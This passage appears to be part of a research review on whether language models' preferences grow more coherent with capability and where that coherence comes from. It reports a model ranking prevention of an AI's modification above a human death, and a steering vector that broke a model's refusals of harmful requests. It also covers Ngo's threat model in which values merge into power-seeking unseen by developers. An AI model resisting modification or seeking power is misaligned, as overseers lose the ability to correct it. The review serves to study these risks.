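| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
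| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A larger model that starts to solve problems that the smaller one always failed may therefore look more incoherent. This could explain part of the trend on hard questions, but it is less likely to explain the difference between long and short attempts with similar accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues expect more failures that resemble industrial accidents and fewer in which an AI consistently pursues a wrong goal. Their findings don't contradict the studies in which preference coherence rises with capability, because a model could rank outcomes consistently in single answers and still lose track of a long task. Varied results also don't prove that a model lacks a stable goal, since an agent can pursue the same goal each time and fail in different ways. To test for a stable goal, researchers would need to check whether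 a model's mistakes on long tasks tend to favour the outcomes it prefers.

### Where do the preferences show up?

Measured preferences show up most clearly in a model's behaviour when it has to choose among several acceptable answers. Examples include recommending or declining to recommend a charity, making a supposedly random choice, choosing which task to do, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and perhaps deciding when to stop trying. Preferences have not reliably affected the quality of models' writing, the accuracy of their answers or their success on longer tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Slama and colleagues, who tested the same preferences in the same models and found strong links with advice but weak or no links with performance.

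A model that does equally good work for every cause could therefore still mislead people through biased advice. Removing the opportunity for bias can help. A coin flip made most models' choices close to random. Coding agents also favoured answers labelled as coming from certain models, and Betley and colleagues removed this bias by telling the agents not to load the labels.

None of these studies tested whether models' unequal valuations of nationalities or religions affect their advice about real people, or whether models make hidden plans to bring about outcomes they prefer. The essay competition makes it less likely that those valuations lead models to try harder, but a model advising a hospital or a charity could favour one group over another without trying harder.

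## Where does the coherence come from?

What makes a model's preferences coherent may differ from what determines which outcomes it prefers. For example, shared training text could explain why GPT-4o and Llama rank the same outcomes highly without explaining why larger models follow their rankings more consistently. Most experiments on training have measured which side a model takes on an issue, not whether its choices form cycles, so the evidence about causes is less direct than the evidence for the trend.

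### Shared text

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that capable models rank outcomes similarly because they learned from overlapping text. Large models tend to develop similar internal descriptions of the world, and the researchers think they may also come to evaluate outcomes similarly. To predict text well, a model has to learn that writers treat a cured disease as good news and an asteroid impact as bad news. Nearly all writers agree about such things, so models trained on their text should end up with similar rankings that contain few contradictions.

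On this account, models should be most coherent on subjects where writers agree. The results of the ladder test in *Incoherent Values?* fit this prediction. Models scored higher on life and species than on religion or personal freedom, although the test had few ladders on these subjects.

Shared training text explains less of models' preferences on contested questions. Americans have written a great deal on both sides of the immigration debate, yet chat models' answers about policy mostly lean left. Either the text leans left overall, or a later stage of training shifts the answers left.

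### What can a base model tell us?

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, as *Incoherent Values?* did for GLM-4.5. The share of curves that rose or stayed level at every step was 10.1 per cent for the base model and 79.5 per cent for the post-trained version (70.7 per cent with reasoning).

But the researchers scored the two versions differently. The post-trained model answered at temperature 0, so it gave its likelier answer almost every time. For the base model, the researchers used log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to give each answer. If they treated those probabilities as win rates, the same preferences could fail under one method and pass under the other, as in this invented example:

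| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the ladder outcome | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Win rate if the model always gives its likelier answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first curve fails because it dips at steps 3 and 6, while the second passes because it is flat. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only about once in 5,040 tries, so if ties were rare, a pass rate of 10.1 per cent would be far better than chance.

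The base model's other scores suggest that its preferences already had some order. The researchers found a rise in 87.4 per cent of its curves, the second-highest share of the 16 configurations they tested. The step numbers also helped to predict its held-out choices on 99 of the 100 ladders. (An appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which is hard to square with a rise in 87.4 per cent of the curves.)

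The comparison therefore can't show that post-training created the ranking. Post-training may have sharpened an existing one, and some of the gap may come from the scoring alone. The researchers also tested only one pair of base and post-trained models, and did not measure how often the base model preferred the better of two steps on the same ladder.

### Which stage of training sets the preferences?

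Two other studies followed models through post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models repeatedly as they were trained. The models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the result depended on the examples. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive one rose by 0.15.

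The next stage, in which models learn to favour the better of two answers, usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the two answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's stance. Pairs built to express opposing values could shift the models too. Even with standard data, the changes were not always small, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

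Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models on different mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. On questions covered by the training, the models leaned further towards the group with the larger share than their training examples did. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions the training had not covered.

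This exaggeration could turn a mixed set of opinions into a more uniform character. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples take the Democratic side. A model that reproduced this mixture at random would take the same party's side on two unrelated questions 58 per cent of the time. If training pushed its agreement with Democrats to 95 per cent, it would do so about 90 per cent of the time. But taking one party's side consistently isn't the same as having transitive preferences, and neither study measured cycles. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering.

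### How easily do the preferences move?

A little further training can change a model's preferences considerably, which might not happen if they came mainly from the original training text. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer like their simulated citizens' assembly, and this removed nearly two thirds of its disagreements with the assembly's majority on held-out questions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had played the assembly's members, so in effect the small model learned to rank outcomes as the larger model's characters did.

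The change carried over less clearly to free text. The share of the model's open-ended answers that named the option with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6 per cent before the training to 30.0 per cent after it. The researchers describe the match as mostly preserved, but the drop could also mean that the training changed the model's one-letter answers more than it changed what the model writes elsewhere.

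Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning could undo a political preference, however strong. All eleven versions of a Llama model returned to an even balance when the new examples were split somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40. Direct preference optimisation preserved more of the old preference, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become balanced.

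A coherent ranking is therefore not necessarily hard to change. However, these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may be harder or easier to change.

### Preferences that nobody aimed for

*AI Revealed Preferences* argues that many task preferences, such as the aversion to tedious work, are "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Indeed, a company selling an assistant has no obvious reason to make it dislike sorting words or answering questions about real estate.

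But training can cause preferences that nobody intended. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, became more neutral about immigration, probably because the version of ChatGPT in those conversations often declined to take sides. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 60–40 imbalance gave a model a stronger lean, and a developer could introduce such an imbalance without noticing. People also often write complaints about tedious work, so a model could pick up that attitude before post-training begins. *AI Revealed Preferences* acknowledges that, without base models to compare, the preferences can't be traced to a particular stage.

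### Does distillation make small models more coherent?

*Incoherent Values?* suggests that distillation may explain why GPT-5.4 mini did better on the ladder test than the larger GPT-5.4. A larger model's outputs may be more uniform than text written by millions of people, so a small model trained on those outputs would absorb fewer conflicting opinions.

GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the family, is evidence against this idea. If OpenAI distilled mini, it probably distilled nano too, yet nano without reasoning had the lowest score of all the post-trained models. Distillation might help only models above a certain size, but the study has too few models to test that.

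There is better evidence that distillation passes on the content of preferences. Liu and colleagues used Llama models with known political leanings as teachers for smaller models from three families. The students acquired their teachers' leanings even when the training material contained only ordinary tasks and no explicit opinion questions. This could help explain why models from different companies agree, if developers train on one another's outputs. The study doesn't show that a student becomes more coherent than its teacher. To test that, researchers would have to measure the coherence of both in the same way, and compare the student with a model of equal size that had learned from human text.

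### How does a model represent a persona's preferences?

Post-training also gives a model its default persona, and a steady persona could make the model's answers more coherent. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the preferences of different personas inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The models chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the request. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

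| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and fitted utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of the probe's training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Effect of steering on the chance of choosing a task | 94 points | 6 points |

A probe could score well just by recognising the kind of task. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a program that turns a text's content into numbers. This second probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first, especially for new topics.

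They also kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. In one test, they told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, and inserted answers that carried out either harmful or harmless requests. The harmless answers scored 4.52 points higher on the probe under the default persona, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher under Kross. The text encoder's scores were still higher for the harmless answers, though by less than before. The preference vector seems to track how good a task is for the current character, not just how harmful it is.

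In Qwen, and in Gemma before the answer began, the gap shrank under Kross but did not reverse. Smaller changes in preference gave more consistent results. For instance, when the researchers told either model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved closely in line with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95).

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strongest settings shown, the chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1 per cent when they subtracted the vector to about 99 per cent when they added it. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. The researchers had found the vector using only the default persona, but it also controlled the choices of six other personas. It could make Kross choose harmless tasks, so it doesn't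 just make the model follow its persona instructions more closely.

In open-ended conversation, however, adding the vector made Kross more cruel but did not make the default persona's answers cruel. The vector also made the default persona comply with 65 per cent of a set of harmful requests that it had always refused before.

Other results limit what the vector can explain. Removing it from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, so Gemma can evidently choose without it. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but steering barely worked in Qwen. That steering test used only ten pairs of tasks. A probe can therefore predict choices very accurately without giving researchers a way to control them.

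### Does the coherence belong to the model or the character?

When Gemma played Kross, its preferences were slightly opposed to its default ones (a correlation of −0.15), so no single ranking could describe its choices in both roles. A single ranking also could not describe the choices of Llama 3.3 70B when Mazeika and colleagues told it to answer as different politicians. Counting the same task as a different outcome for each persona would restore a single ranking, but this kind of relabelling can remove any contradiction. The coherence researchers have measured is therefore best attributed to a model playing a particular character.

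The personas do share some of the model's internal machinery. A probe trained on the default persona predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation, but it would have been negative if the probe had reflected only the default persona's tastes. Across all pairs of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest.

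The probes' errors leaned towards the preferences of whichever persona the researchers trained them on, and the default persona had no special influence. Some researchers suspect that a single underlying agent plays every persona. The result is evidence against one version of this idea, in which the agent's own hidden preferences influence every role. If that version were true, the errors might lean towards those preferences whichever persona the researchers used for training.

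The sharing may also depend on how a persona is made. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist rather than prompting it to act like one, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default persona. Probes did transfer for eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to fit different personas' preferences into a shared space.

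It is less clear whether personas explain why coherence rises with capability, because the study did not compare coherence across models. For personas to explain the trend, more capable models would have to hold their default character more steadily. A base model has no default character, since it continues text that many different writers might have produced. Its answers could mix those writers' rankings, and the mixture can contain cycles even when every writer is consistent. Researchers could test this by giving a base model a detailed character to play and checking whether cycles become rarer.

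### Better comprehension and fewer errors

Coherence could also rise without any change in the models' values. A model with no knowledge of carbon taxes will have trouble ranking one consistently against a rise in interest rates. Even a model with knowledge of both may report its ranking unreliably.

Some of the trend probably comes from errors. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, excluding models with strong position bias weakened the link between capability and fewer cycles. Post-training can also reduce random variation. Liu and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation made models highly confident in their answers, regardless of the mix of opinions in the training examples. That confidence could reduce cycles without improving the ranking.

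Asking weak models more often would help measure this effect. If single answers follow a fixed ranking 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 20 answers will follow it in about 81 per cent of pairs, and the majority of 200 in more than 99 per cent. A weak model with a hidden ranking would therefore look much more coherent after 200 answers per pair, while a model with no ranking or with firmly cyclic preferences would not.

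Random error can't explain everything in the more capable models, since steering a single direction in Gemma reliably changed its choices. It is harder to tell whether weak models lack such a direction or just use it poorly. Mazeika and colleagues found that their probes worked less well in small models, but they had trained each probe on utilities from the model's own answers, which are noisier in small models. If a probe could predict a large model's ranking from a small model's activations, the small model would have much of the same information about which outcomes are better, and its incoherence would look more like a failure to use that information.

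## Is growing coherence an early form of value systematization?

Rising coherence in language models might be an early sign of the process that Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes in *Value systematization* (2023). In this process, an agent's values change as it learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Ngo thinks the later stages could be dangerous. Better comprehension and fewer errors would also make a model's answers more coherent, but without changing its values.

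### Simpler values that cover more

Ngo starts with science, where beliefs go through a similar process. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and Euclid's geometry became a special case of geometry without his fifth postulate. Evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase genetic fitness.

His clearest moral example is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to treat most of them as rules of thumb for increasing welfare. This can change what they do. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

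In less drastic examples, concern for the people around you can grow into concern for a much wider circle, and a child's desire to win games can become an adult's desire for large-scale achievements. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to five basic concerns, including harm. Many Westerners treat the other four as means of preventing harm, so they are less likely to condemn strange acts that hurt nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented. But people rarely systematize their taste in food, and Ngo warns that AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

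A scientist has to balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. An agent systematizing its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of the values it already has. Utilitarianism is very simple, but it has implications that most people reject, so it mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

### Why would an agent simplify its values?

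Training may favour simple values, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and developers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. Ngo compares systematization to grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training examples becomes much better at new ones after further training. The usual explanation is that the network has learned a simpler solution that generalizes better. Developers might also reward AIs for describing their intentions accurately, which could favour intentions that are quick to explain.

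An agent could also have its own reasons to systematize its values. If it has one rule against lying and another against causing harm, it may have no way to resolve conflicts between them and no clear definition of a lie. A broader principle would fill those gaps. Ngo expects highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

Other forces protect existing values. Training changes a network in small steps, and developers have reason to prevent sudden shifts that would make a model unreliable. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect themselves and bargain with a general drive to systematize. A goal that gained influence early might keep some of it, as Ngo's own childhood goals still affect his behaviour. But goals can't always stay the same. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to reach heaven, and who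 learns that heaven doesn't exist, has to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Ngo describes these ideas as speculative and vague.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward there, so the AI might lose the broader value if the narrower one is simpler.

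### How could this produce dangerous goals?

Ngo expects advanced AIs to begin with a mixture of values tied to whatever training rewarded. Users generally approve of some of these, such as honesty and reliability, but approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in some contexts. They may also reward bad values by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy whether or not the AI deserves trust. An AI with this mixture should usually behave acceptably, because betraying its users would conflict with many of its values.

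Systematization could remove this protection. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might merge into a desire for power over the world, while honesty became just a useful strategy. Or, in a better outcome, human morality and cooperation with other AIs might merge into benevolence towards all agents. Ngo worries that developers would find it hard to predict or detect which had happened, especially if the change came only when the AI met a new situation. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election.

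A commenter on the essay objected that people and movements usually seek power as a means to something else, so it would be odd for AIs to want it for its own sake. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals will probably be related to what it was rewarded for, which will likely include things like acquiring tools and resources. He is more sceptical that an AI would come to value only some tiny, meaningless pattern of molecules, because that goal would be so alien to its earlier values that even a moderately conservative agent would resist the change.

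### Two agents with the same ranking

An agent's preferences can be free of contradictions because a few principles generate them, or because it has a long list of separate attitudes that happen to be stable. For example, two agents might rank the same 500 health projects. The first scores each project by multiplying the number of people it helps by the years of healthy life each person gains. The second has memorized those scores as 500 separate attitudes, without learning how the first agent calculated them.

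| Project | First agent's calculation | Second agent's stored score |
|---|---|---|
| A well for a village | 50 people × 4 years = 200 | 200 |
| A liver transplant for a child | 1 person × 40 years = 40 | 40 |
| Flu vaccines for a school | 300 people × 0.1 years = 30 | 30 |
| A hip replacement | 1 person × 5 years = 5 | 5 |

Only the first agent's values are systematized, but both agents make the same choice between every pair of projects. They therefore have the same cycle rate (zero) and the same fitted utilities, which predict their held-out choices equally well. The second agent also passes the lottery test if it averages its stored scores.

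The agents differ when the projects change. If the well would serve only five people, the first agent's score for it falls to 20, below the vaccines. The second agent has no rule for adjusting the well's score, so it may keep ranking the well first. We can also predict where the first agent would rank a project that isn't on the list, but the second agent has no attitude towards it yet.

The two agents' values also differ in how much information it takes to describe them. An arbitrary ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,770 bits (zeros and ones) to specify, while the first agent's rule fits in a sentence. Researchers could therefore measure how much of a model's ranking they can reproduce using a formula with only ten adjustable weights. The result would depend on which concepts the formula can use. As Ngo points out, whether a value is simple for an agent depends on the concepts it already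 uses to understand the world.

No real language model works like the second agent, which relies on a memorized list. Models give fairly consistent answers when comparing things that probably never appeared together in their training text, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, so they must be applying something more general. This is the best argument that coherence involves some systematization. If more capable models contradict themselves less when they do this, their values may be becoming more unified.

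But a general way of judging outcomes doesn't have to be simple. A model that has learned how people react to thousands of kinds of events could judge a new event by its resemblance to many of them. Its judgments would become steadier as its knowledge improved, even if it still valued as many separate things as before. That wouldn't be systematization in Ngo's sense, which requires the values themselves to become simpler.

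### Do the published findings show systematization?

If a model has systematized its values, a few principles should predict its choices in new cases. To test this, researchers could describe outcomes by a few features, such as how many people benefit and by how much, and estimate the weight of each feature from choices about health and money. They could then use those weights to predict choices about animals or politics. Predicting held-out choices between outcomes is a much weaker test, because each outcome already has its own fitted utility.

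Mahajan and colleagues came closer to this by comparing models' rankings of values with their choices in dilemmas, but agreement between the two rose with capability in only one of the three question formats.

The exchange rates give mixed evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple curve often described how a model's utility rose with the number of lives saved. But they fitted a separate curve for each country, as we would expect if the model had a separate attitude to each. GPT-4o tends to value lives in poorer countries more, so a single concern for people in need might explain many of these attitudes. We could test this by checking whether GPT-4o also favours poorer regions within a country. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers are harder to explain this way, because it gave "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" very different values, and no simple principle about people's welfare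 would separate the two.

Systematization should also make old attitudes give way when they conflict with the new principle, as honesty did for the new utilitarian. To test this, researchers would have to follow one model through training, or through a long period of reasoning, and see whether the exceptions to a rule disappear. Most studies of coherence compare finished models, so they can't show that any model's values changed. Bhatia and colleagues followed models through post-training, but they measured support for separate political positions and did not test whether a general rule had replaced them.

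GPT-4o's answers about countries may be a partial example of value systematization. It chose "No preference" whenever it could, perhaps because it was applying a rule that all lives count equally. But it favoured some countries when it had to choose, so any such rule had not replaced its underlying preferences. Strict tests of single models, such as the ladder test, found many exceptions to any simple pattern.

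Liu and colleagues found more suggestive evidence. Models they trained on answers that mostly took one political side leaned the same way on questions the training had not covered, so a broad disposition had apparently formed from many separate opinions. However, that disposition may have been to answer like a typical Democrat or Republican, and each party's positions are a long and partly arbitrary list.

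This suggests a different kind of systematization. Language models already have detailed concepts of many kinds of people, so the simplest way for a model to represent its values may be as those of a particular character. A chat model might then judge outcomes by what a helpful assistant would prefer, as a utilitarian judges them by welfare. This idea is speculative, but it fits the finding that a model's preferences can change completely when it plays a different character. The resulting values would be easy for the model to represent, even though they would be as complicated as the assistant's character.

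Finally, a systematized agent should apply the same principle in different domains. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence of a common scale, since a single direction in a model's activations predicted its preferences even on topics they had left out when training the probe. But a network can compress a complicated judgment into one number, so a common scale doesn't imply a simple principle.

Models behave less consistently across domains. They gave a partner's payoff much less weight in Abels and colleagues' games than in questionnaires, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing a human death mainly when writing a school essay. A model that had adopted one overriding principle would probably do neither, unless it applied the principle very badly.

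### Do people really systematize their values?

Ngo's argument relies heavily on human examples, and several commenters on his essay doubted his interpretation of them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind conflicts with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another commenter agreed and compared a simple statement of one's values to a map. In this commenter's view, people still have their actual values, and will probably feel bad if they follow the map against them.

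This would matter for AI safety because a suppressed value can return. If a model's explicit rule of equality overrides its unequal attitudes without removing them, those attitudes might reappear when nothing prompts the model to apply the rule.

Kulveit also doubted that people have a special process for systematizing values, because he thinks their brains are always reconciling concrete beliefs and goals with more abstract ones. Ngo replied that a process running constantly in everyone doesn't explain why some people systematize their values far more than others of similar intelligence. He also thinks people should systematize their values somewhat, but not fully.

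Human systematization may also be partly cultural. A commenter cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that, even among Westerners, educated people are more likely than working-class people to justify moral judgments by appealing to harm. Scientific thinking may have taught people to look for general principles, a habit they may then have applied to morality. If so, we can't assume that every capable mind will do the same. Language models could learn the habit from people's writing, but they might learn only to talk that way.

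The same commenter distinguished explicit from implicit systematization. Someone whose moral rules conflict could work out a theory that resolves the conflict, or they could decide by feel which rule fits the situation and let that decision refine their sense of both rules. Chess players similarly learn more and more exceptions to the principles they started with. On this view, experience makes an agent's values both more coherent and more complicated.

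This picture fits the evidence from language models at least as well as Ngo's does. Another commenter objected that a chess player's exceptions all serve the simple aim of winning. They do, but people have no equally clear aim that settles their moral conflicts. Ngo distinguishes low-level systematization, such as forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats, from the high-level kind found in moral philosophy, and his argument about dangerous goals mainly concerns the latter.

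Perhaps an agent doesn't need to resolve its conflicts in advance at all. People often go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, and a commenter asked why that should be a problem. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, proposed modelling such an agent as having a separate utility function for each value and choosing the action with the highest total:

U(action) = u₁(action) + u₂(action)

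Suppose u₁ measures honesty and u₂ measures kindness. Telling a friend that their novel is bad scores 5 for honesty and −3 for kindness, for a total of 2. Praising it scores −4 for honesty and 4 for kindness, for a total of 0, so the agent tells the truth. If the truth hurt more and scored −6 for kindness, its total would be −1 and the agent would lie. As long as the scores are stable, these choices will never form a cycle, and the agent keeps both values.

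Ngo answered that the same problem then arises in choosing the scores. Where two values conflict, a small change in either score can reverse the choice, and the agent has no way to know which scores are right. This is a weakness, but it mostly affects close decisions, where noise also produces most preference cycles. An agent could reduce such errors by making its scores more stable, without replacing honesty and kindness with anything simpler.

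Ruthenis also questioned why an agent would replace its values. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob but has influence over the whole economy might aim to improve it because that helps them both. If a better economy stopped helping them, this person would have no reason to continue. The broader aim is only a means to that end, and an agent that forgot this would be making a mistake. A drive for simplicity would therefore have to be strong enough to override the agent's existing values, and Ruthenis noted that having no values would be simplest.

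According to Ngo, this assumes that the original values stay well defined as the agent learns. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments, which they mixed with religious beliefs. Darwin's theory changed what that idea meant. Values that depend on vague concepts may have to change in the same way. This is plausible for a value like respecting nature. It is less plausible for love of a particular friend, since a better understanding of the world doesn't usually make it unclear who the friend is.

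### Does the risk of exploitation make agents coherent?

An agent might also become more coherent because incoherence can make it lose things it values. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the money pump argument to quantities of goods. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she valued an orange at a different number of apples in each trade.

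The same reasoning applies when the goods are lives. Suppose a hospital administrator wants to save as many people as possible. He pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people. If he dropped the transplant and bought the machine, he would save two more people and have $900,000 left. Yudkowsky argues that, apart from complications with very large purchases, an administrator who couldn't save more people by rearranging his spending in this way must act as if he had a consistent price for a life.

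As Yudkowsky says, the argument doesn't determine what anyone should value, or show that the administrator has a price in mind. It also gives no reason to prefer simple values. The agent that memorized 500 scores is as hard to exploit as the one that calculates them, so exploitation could make agents more consistent without making their values more systematic.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether anything about an AI's behaviour follows from such arguments. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't imply pursuing goals. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence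 arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts this as a point of logic but argues that coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. Her argument depends on whether an agent's choices fit its actual preferences. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for less access than $5 would have bought. We could invent a utility function that fits these choices, but if the assistant really wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

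The pressure to change could come from the agent itself, from its developers, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace expects agents that respond to this pressure to become more goal-directed, because they will stop working against themselves. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also expects an agent's preferences to change as little as necessary. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. That would remove the contradiction without shortening the agent's list of values.

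The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley argues that the mathematical theorems people often cite as proof don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness. It doesn't show that an agent that fails to meet them will lose anything. Money pump arguments try to show that, but they need further assumptions.

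Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg. The agent's preferences are incomplete: it has a gap between the two options rather than being indifferent, since an indifferent agent would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Now suppose a dealer offers it the egg plus a dollar, and it turns this down for a later choice between the album and the egg alone. If it then takes the egg alone, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

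The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. If it had refused the egg plus a dollar, it would take the album. Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the coming offers and its own later choices. A capable agent could therefore keep gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, and with those gaps it would not be an expected utility maximizer.

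Thornley's argument shows that agents can keep such gaps safely, but not that they will. Developers might remove the gaps, for example, by training a model to give decisive answers. Forced choices can't show whether this has happened. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, models often gave them, and some of those answers may have reflected gaps that a forced choice would have hidden.

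Exploitation is also an unlikely explanation for the trend in language models' answers. A model loses nothing from a preference cycle among a kayak, an asteroid impact and a change in interest rates, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. The pressure should be stronger when models learn to manage money, time or computing power, because contradictory choices then waste resources and lower the model's reward. If this pressure matters much, models should be more coherent about those resources than about remote events.

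## In which direction would reflection push these preferences?

An agent reflects when it reasons about its own values in a way that may lead it to change them. Most of the evidence on language models concerns something narrower, the reasoning a model writes before a single answer. This reasoning can make a model's choices more consistent, and it can also change which outcomes the model chooses. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a model that favoured one nationality even more firmly after reasoning would be more consistent but no fairer.

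Reasoning within one answer also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts from the same preferences unless the model can look up its earlier conclusions or its developers train it on them.

### Does reasoning make choices more consistent?

In the ladder test, reasoning put more curves in order for five of six models. The results were less favourable in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which compared four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. Reasoning generally made their choices more deterministic. For Qwen 3 8B, the parameter that measures this rose from 0.31 to 0.61. But position bias also grew in all four models. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen's bias switched to the other position. The researchers suggest that reasoning may rationalize the bias instead of correcting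 it.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that Llama 3.3 70B became less consistent in one respect when it reasoned before answering. When comparing countries, the model chose the same country in both orders 87.7 per cent of the time without reasoning, but 81.6 per cent of the time with up to 768 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning can correct mistakes, but it can also add variation because the model's written arguments can reach different conclusions.

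None of these five models is recent or large by current standards. Newer models trained to reason at length may benefit more. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the models that could reason had much weaker position biases than the others.

### Does it make models value lives more equally?

Mazeika told Nostalgebraist that letting models reason brings the exchange rates between lives much closer to 1, and that these results would soon be in the paper. The conference version has no figures for this, so we don't know which models the claim covers or how large the effect is. "Much closer to 1" could describe a fall from 10 to 2, and a rate of 2 would still be a serious bias in a hospital.

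A lower exchange rate also doesn't have to mean that a model cares less about nationality. The rate depends on the gap between two groups' utilities and on how much the model responds to the number of lives, which is the slope a of the fitted curve. A model that reasons may simply notice that 600 is more than 500. In this invented example, either change brings the rate down from 12 to 1.6:

| | Slope a | Gap between groups | Exchange rate | Chance of saving one person in the favoured group over one in the other |
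|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12 to 1 | 64% |
| Reasoning draws attention to numbers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 64% |
| Reasoning weakens the group preference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 53% |

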